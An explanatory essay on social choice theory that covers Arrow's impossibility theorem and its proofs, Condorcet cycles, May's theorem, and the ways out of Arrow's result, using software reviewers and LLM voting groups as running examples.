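# Dictators, majorities and faulty voters: what social choice theory says about relying on one decision-maker

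## Voters, decision rules and dictators

Social choice theory is the study of procedures that turn many opinions into one decision. It covers elections, juries, committees and panels of experts. The method is mostly mathematical. A theorist lists the conditions a good procedure should meet, then works out which procedures, if any, meet them all. Two Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, founded the subject in the eighteenth century, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950.

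Social choice theory also covers dictatorship, in which one voter named in advance settles everything, though this hardly looks like a group decision. Theorists keep returning to it partly because Arrow proved that, with three or more options, it is the only procedure that meets a few reasonable-looking conditions. Many working arrangements also give one decision-maker the final say, such as a newspaper's chief editor or a program that reads the advice of other programs and then acts. A group that sets up such an arrangement may want to know what it is giving up.

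Suppose five reviewers must approve or reject a change to a piece of software. Each reviewer is a *voter*, meaning any person, device or program whose opinion goes into the decision. Each voter submits a *ballot*, here either "approve" or "reject". A *profile* is the full list of ballots on one occasion, and since each of the five voters has two possible ballots, there are 2⁵ = 32 profiles. A *decision rule* is a fixed procedure that takes a profile and returns a group decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* codes the two votes as 1 and −1, so majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the total.

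On this definition, a rule is a table that gives a decision for each profile. Two committees with different routines therefore have the same rule if they reach the same decision on every profile. For five reviewers who must each say yes or no, the table has 32 rows, each with two possible entries, so there are 2³² possible rules, or a little over four billion. One of them is majority rule, and exactly five are dictatorships, one for each reviewer.

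A weighted vote can also be a dictatorship. If reviewer 1 has five votes and the other four reviewers have one each, the committee still collects ballots and adds them up, but reviewer 1 always wins because the others have only four votes in total. With three votes, reviewer 1 would still have a lot of influence but would lose if the other four voted together.

Yes-or-no decisions are the simplest case. If the reviewers instead have three options, such as merging the change now, merging it after revision, or rejecting it, a ballot can be a ranking, perhaps with ties. Some rules return a group ranking of all the options, while others return a single choice. The top option in a group ranking can serve as the group's choice, though a tie for first place requires a further step to break it. A single choice doesn't determine how the group ranks the other options.

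In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow wanted a ranking of all the options because a community makes choices repeatedly, and not every option is available every time. Once it has ranked the options, it can take the highest one that remains. If the reviewers' first choice is "merge after revision" and the author then leaves the project, they can move to the next available option in their ranking. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that return a ranking, while the later Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about voters who gain by lying, applies to rules that return one winner.

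### What makes a voter a dictator

Arrow calls a rule dictatorial if there is some individual *i* such that whenever *i* prefers *x* to *y*, so does society, "regardless of the orderings of all individuals other than *i*". If $x P_i y$ means that voter *i* strictly prefers *x* to *y*, and $x P y$ means that the group does, then voter *d* is a dictator if $x P_d y$ implies $x P y$ for every pair of options and every profile that the rule has to handle.

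To be a dictator, a voter must determine the outcome on every profile. Suppose the reviewers vote one after another, the first four split two against two, and reviewer 5 then approves. People might say that the decision was hers, but her vote decided it only because the others happened to split. Had three of them rejected the change, her approval would have made no difference. In any three-to-two vote, each of the three winners could have reversed the result by switching sides, so the vote has three deciding voters at once. Under majority rule, the voters who could tip a close vote change from profile to profile, whereas a dictator is the same person on every profile and can be identified from the rule before anyone votes.

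The definition covers only strict preferences, so other people's ballots may still settle the choice between two options, but only when the dictator is indifferent between them. Arrow presumes that the dictator would then leave the choice to some or all of the other voters.

A person can fit this definition of a dictator without having power in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. He joins a committee of three that decides by majority. His neighbour always shares his preferences, which makes two votes out of three, so the group always agrees with him. Zelig is therefore a dictator under the definition, although he is the only member with no influence on the outcome. This is possible because profiles in which he stands alone cannot arise. Once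 the rule has to handle every logically possible profile, as Arrow's theorem requires, a dictator is someone who prevails even when everybody else wants the opposite, and Zelig no longer qualifies.

The same point applies to identifying a dictator from past decisions. A reviewer who has been on the winning side in all fifty votes may control the outcome, have ordinary opinions, or be copying a colleague. Only votes in which that reviewer wanted one thing and the other four wanted another can help show whether the reviewer is a dictator.

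### Three arrangements with a single decider

People use the word "dictator" for at least two arrangements that do not fit Arrow's definition. One is the *informed decider*, a single voter who sees the other ballots and then decides alone. The other is the *random ballot*, which adopts the ballot of one voter drawn by lot. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, test both on groups of language models and call them "informed dictatorial" and "blind dictatorial". The names are fairly natural, since one voter determines the outcome in both cases.

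The random ballot is the easier one to distinguish from Arrow's dictator, because no voter is fixed before the draw as the one whose ballot will count. If two reviewers approve and three reject, the change goes through with probability 2/5. The random ballot is not strictly a rule of the kind defined above, because the same profile can lead to different decisions on different draws.

A decision-maker who knows the others' opinions is harder to classify. Suppose reviewer 5 reads the other four ballots before deciding. If most of them agree, she goes with that majority, and if they split two against two, she follows her own opinion. In all 32 profiles of initial opinions, the result matches the majority of the five, so the arrangement is majority rule when judged by its inputs and outputs. Reviewer 5 is not a dictator, because she gives up her own view whenever at least three of her colleagues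 disagree with it.

If her final decision counts as her ballot, she is a dictator by construction, because the outcome always matches that decision. Counting it this way hides the effect that the other four had on her. Her policy also matters, because an informed decider who listens to the others but never changes her mind is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Suppose reviewer 5 becomes faulty and her account approves every change, perhaps because someone has taken it over. The table compares four arrangements, first by their outcomes on one sample profile when no reviewer is faulty, and then by the number of profiles on which the fault changes the outcome.

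| Arrangement | Decision when 1 and 5 approve and 2, 3 and 4 reject | Profiles (of 32) on which the fault in reviewer 5 changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 5 is Arrow's dictator | Approve | 16 |
| Reviewer 5 is an informed decider with the policy above | Reject | 16 |
| Random ballot | Approve, with probability 2/5 | 16, but only if the lot falls on reviewer 5 |
| Majority vote of all five | Reject | 6 |

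A working informed decider and a majority vote agree on every profile. With reviewer 5 broken, they come apart. The stuck decider approves all 16 changes that the majority would have turned down, including the one that all five reviewers would have rejected. In a plain majority vote the same fault matters only when the other four split evenly and reviewer 5, in good order, would have rejected the change, which happens on six profiles. (These are counts of profiles. They become probabilities only if all profiles are equally likely, which is a strong assumption about real reviewers.)

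Being a dictatorship in Arrow's sense is therefore different from having a *single point of failure*, a component whose fault alone makes the whole system fail. The informed decider can have a single point of failure without being a dictatorship. As Zhao and colleagues replaced working models with ones that answered at random, the informed decider was the first arrangement to collapse. A working decider can also go wrong if it receives bad information. In a variant of the experiment, the deciding model received random ballots instead of the real ones, and its accuracy fell.

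A majority vote also depends on whoever counts it, and a faulty counter can announce any result. But anyone who holds the five ballots can check the count in a few seconds. Reviewer 5's reading of her colleagues' opinions is harder to check, because repeating it might give a different answer.

### Preferences and judgments

An approve-or-reject ballot can express either a preference or a judgment about a fact. If the reviewers are deciding whether the program should greet its users in a formal or a friendly tone, their ballots express preferences, and no fact makes some of them right and others mistaken. If they are deciding whether the change will crash the program on older computers, each ballot is a judgment about something that is true or false however they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a jury's verdict and an expert panel's finding on whether a technology is safe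 as examples of such judgments, and refers to rules that "track the truth".

The standard for a good rule depends on the task. When the reviewers combine preferences, one can ask whether the rule treats them equally, whether it respects a unanimous wish, and how many of them end up on the losing side. A dictatorship does badly here almost by definition, however clever the dictator. When they combine judgments, the obvious test is how often the group gets the answer right, and a single expert may well be the better choice. If reviewer 3 wrote the part of the program that is at risk and the other four have never seen it, counting the others' votes may only make the group less accurate.

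Arrow observed that philosophers who believed in an objective social good, independent of what individuals want, could use that belief to justify government by an elite with special insight into it. He added that the belief does not necessarily lead to that conclusion. The theory of judgments supports him, because even where a right answer exists, whether one expert finds it more often than a group does is an empirical question.

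Arrow's theorem and Condorcet's voting cycles, in which majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, are primarily results about preferences. Condorcet's jury theorem, which says when a majority is more accurate than its members, is about judgments. All work on shared errors is also about judgments, because a voter can err only if there is a correct answer. The same is true of tests that score models on multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their own experiments, and suggest that a benchmark for preferences would have to measure how well the group's decision represents its members.

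Some results hold for both tasks. The number of broken or hostile ballots a majority can outvote depends only on the count, as does how often one changed ballot flips the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that Arrow's proof works for any rankings, including rankings of hypotheses by how believable they are, or of one person's options under several criteria. Whether his conditions are still reasonable for those rankings has to be argued case by case.

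### What can go wrong with a voter, and how a language model votes

A voter *fails* when their ballot never arrives or no longer relates to the question. A voter *misreports* when their ballot contradicts their own judgment, as when a reviewer thinks a code change is fine but rejects it to hold up a rival. A voter is *honestly wrong* when they report a mistaken judgment, as when a reviewer reads the code carefully but misses a bug. You can't tell from a "reject" ballot alone which of these produced it, or whether the reviewer found a real fault.

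Some of the voters discussed below are language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues, which lets it answer questions. To collect a vote, a programmer sends the model the software change and asks it to reply "approve" or "reject", and a short script records the reply as a ballot. Ranked ballots work the same way. Zhao and colleagues told each model its number in a group of raters, showed it five worked examples, and then asked it to rank all the possible answers to a question in order of preference. The models did not see each other's ballots.

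Within each group, all the voters were copies of the same model. They could still disagree, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Some replies contained no usable ballot, so Zhao and colleagues had to calculate some results from incomplete profiles for two of the smaller models, in tests that asked for numerical scores as well as a ranking.

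## Why Arrow's conditions leave only a dictator

Three reviewers must rank three options for a software change: merge it now (A), merge it after revision (B), or reject it (C). Reviewer 1 ranks them A, B, C from best to worst; reviewer 2 ranks them B, C, A; and reviewer 3 ranks them C, A, B. Reviewer 3 might put B last because they think a rushed revision would do more harm than the original change. The reviewers agree to compare the options two at a time and decide each pair by majority vote.

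| Pair | Reviewers on each side | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 and 3 prefer A, 2 prefers B | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B against C | 1 and 2 prefer B, 3 prefers C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C against A | 2 and 3 prefer C, 1 prefers A | C, by 2 to 1 |

The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the *Condorcet cycle*, which Condorcet described in 1785. Although each reviewer has a favourite, the group doesn't, because whichever option it picks, two of the three reviewers would prefer the same alternative.

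A real committee would probably stop after two votes, and then the order of voting decides the result. If the reviewers vote on A and B first and put the winner against C, they reject the change. If they start with B and C, they merge now, and if they start with C and A, they merge after revision. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three results, even without voting.

Cycles aren't very common in a group this small. Three voters who each strictly rank three options can produce 6³ = 216 profiles, and 12 of these, or one in 18, give a cycle. The reviewers might still hope to avoid those cycles by counting their ballots differently. Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied particular procedures one at a time, but Arrow began with a list of conditions.

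### The five conditions

Let $x R_i y$ mean that voter $i$ likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and let $x R y$ mean the same for the group. $P_i$ and $P$ again stand for strict preference, and $R^{xy}$ is the part of a ranking $R$ that concerns only $x$ and $y$. For each condition, the last column of the table gives a rule that breaks that condition but meets the other four.

| Condition | In words | In symbols | A rule that breaks only this condition |
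|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule handles every possible profile | Every list $\langle R_1, \ldots, R_n \rangle$ of rankings has a result $R$ | Pairwise majority, used only on profiles where it yields a ranking |
| Group ranking | The result is complete and transitive, perhaps with ties | $xRy$ or $yRx$; if $xRy$ and $yRz$, then $xRz$ | Pairwise majority, used on all profiles |
| Unanimity | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group | If $xP_iy$ for every $i$, then $xPy$ | The same fixed ranking every time |
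| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two | For profiles $\langle R_i \rangle$ and $\langle S_i \rangle$: if $R_i^{xy} = S_i^{xy}$ for every $i$, then $R^{xy} = S^{xy}$ | Borda's method of points |
| No dictator | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail | There is no $d$ such that $xP_dy$ implies $xPy$ for all $x$, $y$ and all profiles | Copy voter 1's ranking |

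Unrestricted domain requires a rule to work for every possible profile, however strange. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties count, so a rule for three voters must handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Arrow included this condition because people may have to choose a procedure before they know anything about each other's preferences.

Independence is the hardest condition to grasp. Suppose the three reviewers change their rankings to B, A, C, then C, A, B, then B, C, A. Reviewer 1 still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A, as in the cycle above. Independence requires the group to rank A against C the same way in both cases, wherever B has moved. Pairwise majority satisfies this because a vote between A and C ignores B.

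Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments, so a person can reject one without making a logical error. Each looks fairly mild on its own. His theorem is that, with a finite number of voters and at least three options, no rule meets all five, so any rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship has a dictator. With only two options, a cycle is impossible and majority rule meets all five conditions. Kenneth May's theorem gives majority rule a special standing in that case.

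### Finding the dictator

Arrow's original proof showed that some voter is decisive, and then that a decisive voter must be a dictator. Salvador Barberà later shortened the argument by using a *pivotal* voter, one who can change the group's ranking of two options by changing their own ballot. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, simplified it again by looking for a voter who can move an option from the bottom of the group ranking to the top. His first proof starts with a rule that meets all the conditions except possibly the ban on dictators, and finds the dictator in four steps.

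The opening step concerns an option on which opinion is completely polarised. Suppose every voter ranks B either strictly first or strictly last. Then the group must also rank B strictly first or strictly last, even if the voters split half and half. Imagine that it didn't. Since there are at least three options, there would be two others, say A and C, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Now let every voter move C above A. B sits at one end of every ballot, so nobody has to change their ranking of A against B, or of C against B, to do this. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. By transitivity it ranks A at least as high as C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so by unanimity the group does too, which is a contradiction. (Unrestricted domain also matters here, because the rule has to return a ranking for the altered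 ballots.)

Next, suppose every voter ranks B last. By unanimity, so does the group. Now let the voters, one at a time, move B from the bottom of their ballots to the top, leaving the order of the other options unchanged. Once the last voter has done this, everyone ranks B first, and by unanimity so does the group. Because the number of voters is finite, there must be a first voter whose switch moves B off the bottom of the group ranking. Every ballot at that point still has B at the top or bottom, so the group ranking can't place B in the middle and must place it first.

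Suppose there are five voters and voter 3 is the one whose switch changes the outcome, though which voter this is depends on the rule. The table shows the ballots just before and just after that switch, along with a test profile that combines features of both.

| Profile | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Voters 4 and 5 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | B first | B last | B last | B last |
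| After the switch | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| Test | B first, A and C in any order | A, then B, then C | B last, A and C in any order | A, then B, then C |

In the test profile, all five voters rank A against B as they did before the switch. The group put A above B then, so by independence it still does. All five also rank B against C as they did after the switch, when the group put B above C, so by independence it still does. By transitivity, the group puts A above C. The other four voters were free to rank A and C in any order, and by independence the position of B doesn't affect how the group ranks A and C, so the group prefers A to C whenever voter 3 does. The same argument with A and C swapped covers C over A, and with more than three options it covers every pair that leaves out B.

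That leaves the pairs that include B, such as A and B. Repeating the whole argument with C in the role of B shows that some voter dictates over every pair that leaves out C, including A and B. This voter must be voter 3, because when voter 3 moved B from last to first, the group's ranking of A and B reversed although nobody else had changed their ballot. That couldn't have happened if somebody else dictated over A and B. The same reasoning covers B and C, so voter 3 dictates over every pair.

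Majority rule avoids a dictator only by giving up transitivity, which the proof relies on. With five voters, voter 3 is again the one whose switch lifts B to the top. In the test profile, let voters 1 and 2 rank B, C, A, voter 3 rank A, B, C, and voters 4 and 5 rank C, A, B. Then A beats B and B beats C, each by three to two, as the proof requires. Transitivity would mean that A also beats C, but C beats A by four to one. These are Condorcet's three rankings, two of them held by two voters each, and they produce his cycle.

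Textbooks often introduce Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, and recent work has made the connection exact. D'Antoni (2025), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, proved that every non-dictatorial rule has a profile that leads to a contradiction, and gave a simple procedure for finding it. His proof covers ballots without ties. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extended the connection to ballots with ties.

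The theorem can also be proved using coalitions. A coalition is *decisive* if, for every pair of options $x$ and $y$, the group prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever all the coalition's members do. By unanimity, the set of all voters is decisive. Take any decisive coalition with at least two members, and split it into a left part and a right part. Let the left part rank A, B, C, the right part B, C, A, and everyone outside the coalition C, A, B, which is Condorcet's profile. The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the group does too. If the group puts A above C, the left part has prevailed on that pair against everybody else. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so by transitivity B is above A, and the right part has prevailed on that pair against everybody else. By unanimity and independence, a coalition that must prevail on one pair against everybody else is decisive on all pairs. So one of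 the two parts is itself decisive, and it can be split in the same way. With finitely many voters, repeated splitting must end with a single decisive voter. In an infinite population the coalitions could go on shrinking forever, which is why the theorem needs a finite one.

### What the theorem does not show

Arrow's theorem is not an argument for dictatorship. Arrow proved that five conditions conflict, including the ban on dictators, but the proof gives no reason to drop that condition rather than any other. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that the theorem makes the idea of government by the will of the people incoherent. Others reply that nobody could reasonably demand all five conditions.

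The theorem also does not account for voters' faults or accuracy. A rule that copies voter 1's ranking meets the same four conditions whether voter 1 is the best expert available or a broken program that ranks the options alphabetically.

### The ways out, and what they cost

A group that doesn't want a dictator has to give up one of the other conditions. The most attractive one to drop is unrestricted domain, but a group can do this only if it already knows something about its members' preferences. Suppose the reviewers are deciding whether to test a release for one, two or four weeks. Each has a favourite length and likes the options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, pairwise majority always yields a ranking,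 with the median voter's favourite at the top. If three reviewers favour one, two and four weeks, the majority choice is two. The median voter isn't a dictator as long as different people can be in the middle on different occasions.

The profile behind the Condorcet cycle isn't single-peaked, no matter how the options are arranged on a line. Morreau (2014) leaves showing this as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. In Condorcet's profile each option is ranked last by somebody, so none of them can go in the middle.

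Black's result needs an odd number of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two voters who rank C, A, B and B, C, A, which is single-peaked along the line B, C, A. They tie on A against B and on B against C, so transitivity would require a tie on A against C, but both prefer C to A. Adding a fixed extra ballot, which Hervé Moulin calls a "phantom voter", solves this. A larger problem is that no rule can guarantee single-peaked preferences. Christian List and colleagues published evidence in 2013 that discussion sometimes brings a group closer to them, but it can't be relied on to do so.

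Another way to avoid a dictator is to require less than full transitivity. Arrow came to defend transitivity by arguing that the group's choice should not depend on the order in which it compares the options. Charles Plott later pointed out that this only requires strict preference to be transitive, not ties. The two-voter example above would then be acceptable, since A could tie with B and B with C even though C is ranked above A.

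Amartya Sen found a rule that meets this weaker demand and all of Arrow's other conditions, but Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule is an oligarchy. The group adopts any strict preference shared by all members of a fixed set of voters, the oligarchs, and each oligarch can veto any strict preference of the group. If all five reviewers are oligarchs, a four-to-one vote produces a tie. On Condorcet's profile, with all three reviewers as oligarchs, every option ties with every other, which removes the cycle but leaves the group without a decision. A smaller oligarchy would deadlock less often but ignore more people, and an oligarchy with only one member is a dictatorship.

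A group can also give up independence, as many working procedures do. Under Borda's method with four options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, then two, then one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voter 1 ranks A, B, C, D, while voters 2 and 3 both rank B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If voter 1 moves B to the bottom of the list, B falls to 9 points and A wins. The group's ranking of A and B has flipped, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Points always give a complete and transitive ranking, so Borda's method never cycles, but it gives voter 1 a reason to lie. Borda reportedly replied indignantly to this objection that he had designed his scheme for honest people. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem extends the problem well beyond Borda's method.

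Arrow defended independence by arguing that if a candidate dies after the vote, the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead one. The example doesn't quite fit, because it removes an option while everyone's preferences stay the same, whereas the condition compares two different sets of preferences over the same options. Gerry Mackie also objects that "irrelevant" options can be relevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would require the ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. The best argument for independence is probably the one about lying, although Arrow didn't rely on it.

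The remaining way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. Suppose each reviewer grades every option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the group ranks the options by their median grades. The grades below are consistent with the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle.

| Option | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable | Acceptable |
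| B | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| C | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |

The result is B, then A, then C, with no cycle, even though two of the three reviewers prefer A to B. With an odd number of voters, median grading meets all five of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. Independence, for example, then means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on the grades those two receive.

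Grades also have to mean the same thing to everyone. If reviewer 1 were a harsher marker, and gave A, B and C the grades good, poor and terrible, the medians would be acceptable, poor and poor, and A would come top, even though reviewer 1's order of preference would be the same as before. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a more refined version of median grading, insist on a common language of grades for this reason. If voters' thresholds can differ widely, an impossibility much like Arrow's returns. Sen similarly found that numbers for the strength of each person's preferences help only if they can be compared between people, in which case the group can add them up. Arrow had assumed that such comparisons make no sense. In a 2012 interview, he acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover letting voters grade the options.

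### Rules that almost never produce a cycle

Accepting an occasional cycle might seem less drastic than any of these options. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule meeting the other conditions fails on at least one profile. With three options and $n$ voters there are $6^n$ profiles of strict rankings, which is more than three quadrillion for 20 voters. If only one of them were bad, it would hardly matter.

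Gil Kalai and Elchanan Mossel studied whether a rule can have so few. They assume that each voter independently draws a strict ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. For three options, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6.

Under independence, a rule for three options splits into three yes-or-no rules: $f$ for A against B, $g$ for B against C, and $h$ for C against A. Each rule's value is 1 if the first-named option wins and −1 if it loses. The group's preferences form a cycle exactly when all three values are the same, so the probability of a cycle is $\mathbb{P}[f = g = h]$.

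Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, found a formula for the probability of a consistent outcome. He used it to prove an approximate version of Arrow's theorem for balanced rules, which are rules that put each option above each other option with probability exactly 1/2. In Mossel's statement of the result, there is a constant $K$ such that if a balanced rule for three options satisfies independence and cycles with probability less than $\varepsilon$, then it differs from some dictatorship on less than a share $K\varepsilon$ of profiles. (A "dictatorship" here may also be a rule that always reverses one voter's ranking.)

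In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, Mossel (2009) removed the requirement of balance and allowed any number of options. If balance isn't required, a rule can avoid cycles without a dictator. For instance, it can always put A on top and let a majority decide between B and C. Mossel identified every rule that satisfies independence and never cycles. Each one sorts the options into blocks and ranks the blocks in a fixed order, whatever the voters want. A block of three or more options has a dictator, or a voter whose ranking is reversed, and a block of two can use any rule that lets either option win. He proved that any rule that satisfies independence and almost never cycles must agree with one of these rules on almost all profiles. How rare the cycles must be doesn't depend on the number of voters, so the result holds for large electorates too. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020)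 similarly notes that ignoring a vanishing share of profiles does not avoid Arrow's conclusion.

One example of the trade-off is a rule under which the group follows voter 1 on every pair of options unless all the other voters disagree. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator, so it must sometimes produce a cycle. With five voters and random rankings, the probability of a cycle is 25/648, or about 3.9%, compared with 6.9% for pairwise majority. With 21 voters, it falls below one in a million, while the probability for pairwise majority rises to about 8%. But with that many voters, the other 20 almost never overrule voter 1, so the rule is nearly a dictatorship.

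Mossel's proof extends the idea of a pivotal voter. Suppose one voter has a fair chance of tipping the group's decision on A against B, and a different voter has a fair chance of tipping it on B against C. Then there is a reasonable chance that both can do so on the same profile, and when they can, at least one of the 36 combinations of their two ballots produces a cycle. So a rule that rarely cycles can't have two such voters. If no voter has much effect on more than one pair, cycles are still fairly common unless some option nearly always comes first or last. If a single voter has a large effect on at least two pairs, and nobody else has much effect on any, the rule either cycles fairly often or is close to one of the degenerate rules.

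Mossel proved that a rule at distance $\varepsilon$ from the nearest degenerate rule must cycle with frequency at least $\exp(-C/\varepsilon^{21})$, where $C$ is a constant. This bound is extremely small for any moderate $\varepsilon$. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) raised it to a constant times $\varepsilon^3$ for a fixed number of options, and showed that the power of three is essentially the best possible. Keller conceded that the constant his proof yields is extremely low, so the formula is not suitable for predicting how often a real committee will run into a cycle.

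The assumption about random ballots is a more serious limit. Mossel showed that the rankings need not be equally likely, as long as each has some chance of occurring and is exactly as likely as its reverse, but the voters must still be independent. Reviewers who have read the same code and talked to the same colleagues are not independent. If their preferences are also single-peaked and their number is odd, pairwise majority will never produce a cycle, even though majority rule is far from a dictatorship.

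## What majority rule guarantees, and what it loses with three or more options

With two options, majority rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions, but so do many other rules. A committee would also meet them if it counted reviewer 1's vote twice, or merged a change only when two-thirds of the voters approved. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) gives a stricter list that only majority rule satisfies.

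### May's theorem

Let $D_i$ be 1 if voter $i$ prefers $x$, −1 if voter $i$ prefers $y$, and 0 if voter $i$ is indifferent. A rule $f$ must turn every possible list $(D_1, \ldots, D_n)$ into exactly one group result, which is 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means a tie. The rule must also meet three conditions.

*Anonymity* means that the result stays the same if the voters swap ballots among themselves. *Neutrality* means that if every voter reverses their preference, the result reverses too, so $f(-D_1, \ldots, -D_n) = -f(D_1, \ldots, D_n)$. *Positive responsiveness* means that if the result is $x$ or a tie, and one voter moves towards $x$ while the others stay the same, the new result must be $x$.

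Majority rule clearly meets these conditions. The proof that no other rule does starts with anonymity, which implies that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the two sides are equal and the result is $x$. If every voter reverses, neutrality requires the result to be $y$. But the numbers on each side haven't changed, so the result must still be $x$, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out $y$, so equal numbers always give a tie.

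Now suppose $x$ leads by one vote. If one of its supporters became indifferent, the sides would be equal and the result would be a tie. When that supporter returns to $x$, positive responsiveness makes $x$ the winner. By the same argument, $x$ also wins when it leads by two votes, then three, and so on. By neutrality, $y$ wins whenever it leads, so the rule is majority rule.

A dictatorship always violates anonymity. If the dictator votes for $x$ and somebody else votes for $y$, swapping their ballots changes the result. A dictatorship can satisfy neutrality, because the result reverses when the dictator's preference does. Whether it satisfies positive responsiveness depends on what happens when the dictator is indifferent. A rule that copies the dictator's ballot then declares a tie, and one more vote for $x$ from another voter doesn't break it. If the rule instead lets the other voters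 decide by majority whenever the dictator is indifferent, it meets every condition except anonymity.

In May's terms, the unavoidable objection to a dictator is that the voters don't count equally. This objection matters more when the voters are combining preferences than when they are judging a fact.

The other conditions are also open to dispute. Hansen's slides on May's paper, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (2009), give rules that each break one condition. A two-thirds requirement breaks neutrality because it favours the option that doesn't need two-thirds. The reviewers may want that bias if merging a faulty change does more damage than delaying a good one. A rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness, which requires a single extra vote to break any tie. This unanimity rule would satisfy a weaker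 condition, that extra support never hurts an option.

May thought that his result would extend to more options, since a group could build its choice from its decisions on pairs. Arrow objected that this works only if those decisions are transitive. In a Condorcet cycle, the three pairwise results don't determine what to choose from all three options. Arrow also pointed out that with more than two options, several methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks.

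### Four rules on the same nine ballots

Suppose the project now has nine reviewers, who again choose between merging a change now (A), merging it after revision (B) and rejecting it (C). From best to worst, four rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A.

Under *plurality*, the option with the most first places wins, even if it has fewer than half of them. The *Borda count* is the points method from the previous section, here with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. In each round of *instant-runoff voting*, the option with the fewest first places drops out, and each ballot that had it on top then counts for the highest remaining option on that ballot. The rounds repeat until one option is left.

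*Ranked pairs* starts from the majority vote between each pair of options. It goes through the results from the largest victory to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The accepted results form a ranking, and the option at the top wins. If three options form a cycle with victories of different sizes, the rule discards the narrowest victory.

In pairwise votes on the nine ballots, B beats C by seven to two and A by five to four, and C beats A by five to four. B is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option head-to-head.

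| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, B 3, C 2 | A |
| Borda count | A 17, B 21, C 16 | B |
| Instant-runoff | C drops out, then B beats A by 5 to 4 | B |
| Ranked pairs | All three pairwise results fit the ranking B, C, A | B |

Plurality picks A, which five of the nine reviewers rank last. A would lose a head-to-head vote against either B or C, but the reviewers who oppose it split their first-place votes between those two. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, describe the same effect in the 2016 Republican primaries. Donald Trump did not get a majority in any of his first 17 victories, and they attribute this to mainstream Republicans splitting the vote against him.

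The three rules that choose B here don't always agree. Suppose one of the reviewers who rank B, C, A decides that rejecting the change would be best, and submits C, B, A instead. A now has four first places, B two and C three. Under instant-runoff, B is eliminated, its two ballots pass to C, and C beats A by five to four. But B is still the Condorcet winner, since it beats A by five to four and C by six to three. B loses because it has many second places but few first places, and instant-runoff ignores a ballot's second choice until its first choice has been eliminated. The Borda count and ranked pairs still choose B.

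Ranked pairs always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. The rule discards a victory only when it conflicts with results already accepted, and those results can't place another option above the Condorcet winner, because the Condorcet winner doesn't lose to any option. When there is no Condorcet winner, some majority will prefer a different option to the one the rule chooses. With the three reviewers in Condorcet's cycle, all three victories are two to one, so the outcome depends entirely on how the rule breaks ties.

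### When a majority's favourite loses

The Borda count did well on the nine ballots, but it can reject an option that more than half of the voters rank first. Suppose three of five reviewers rank A, B, C, and the other two rank B, C, A. A has a majority of first places and beats both alternatives by three to two. The points are:

- A: 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11
- B: 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12
- C: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

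B wins by one point. Without C, each ballot would give two points for first place and one for second, and A would win eight to seven. C comes last by a wide margin, but two reviewers ranked it between B and A, which increases B's lead over A on their ballots.

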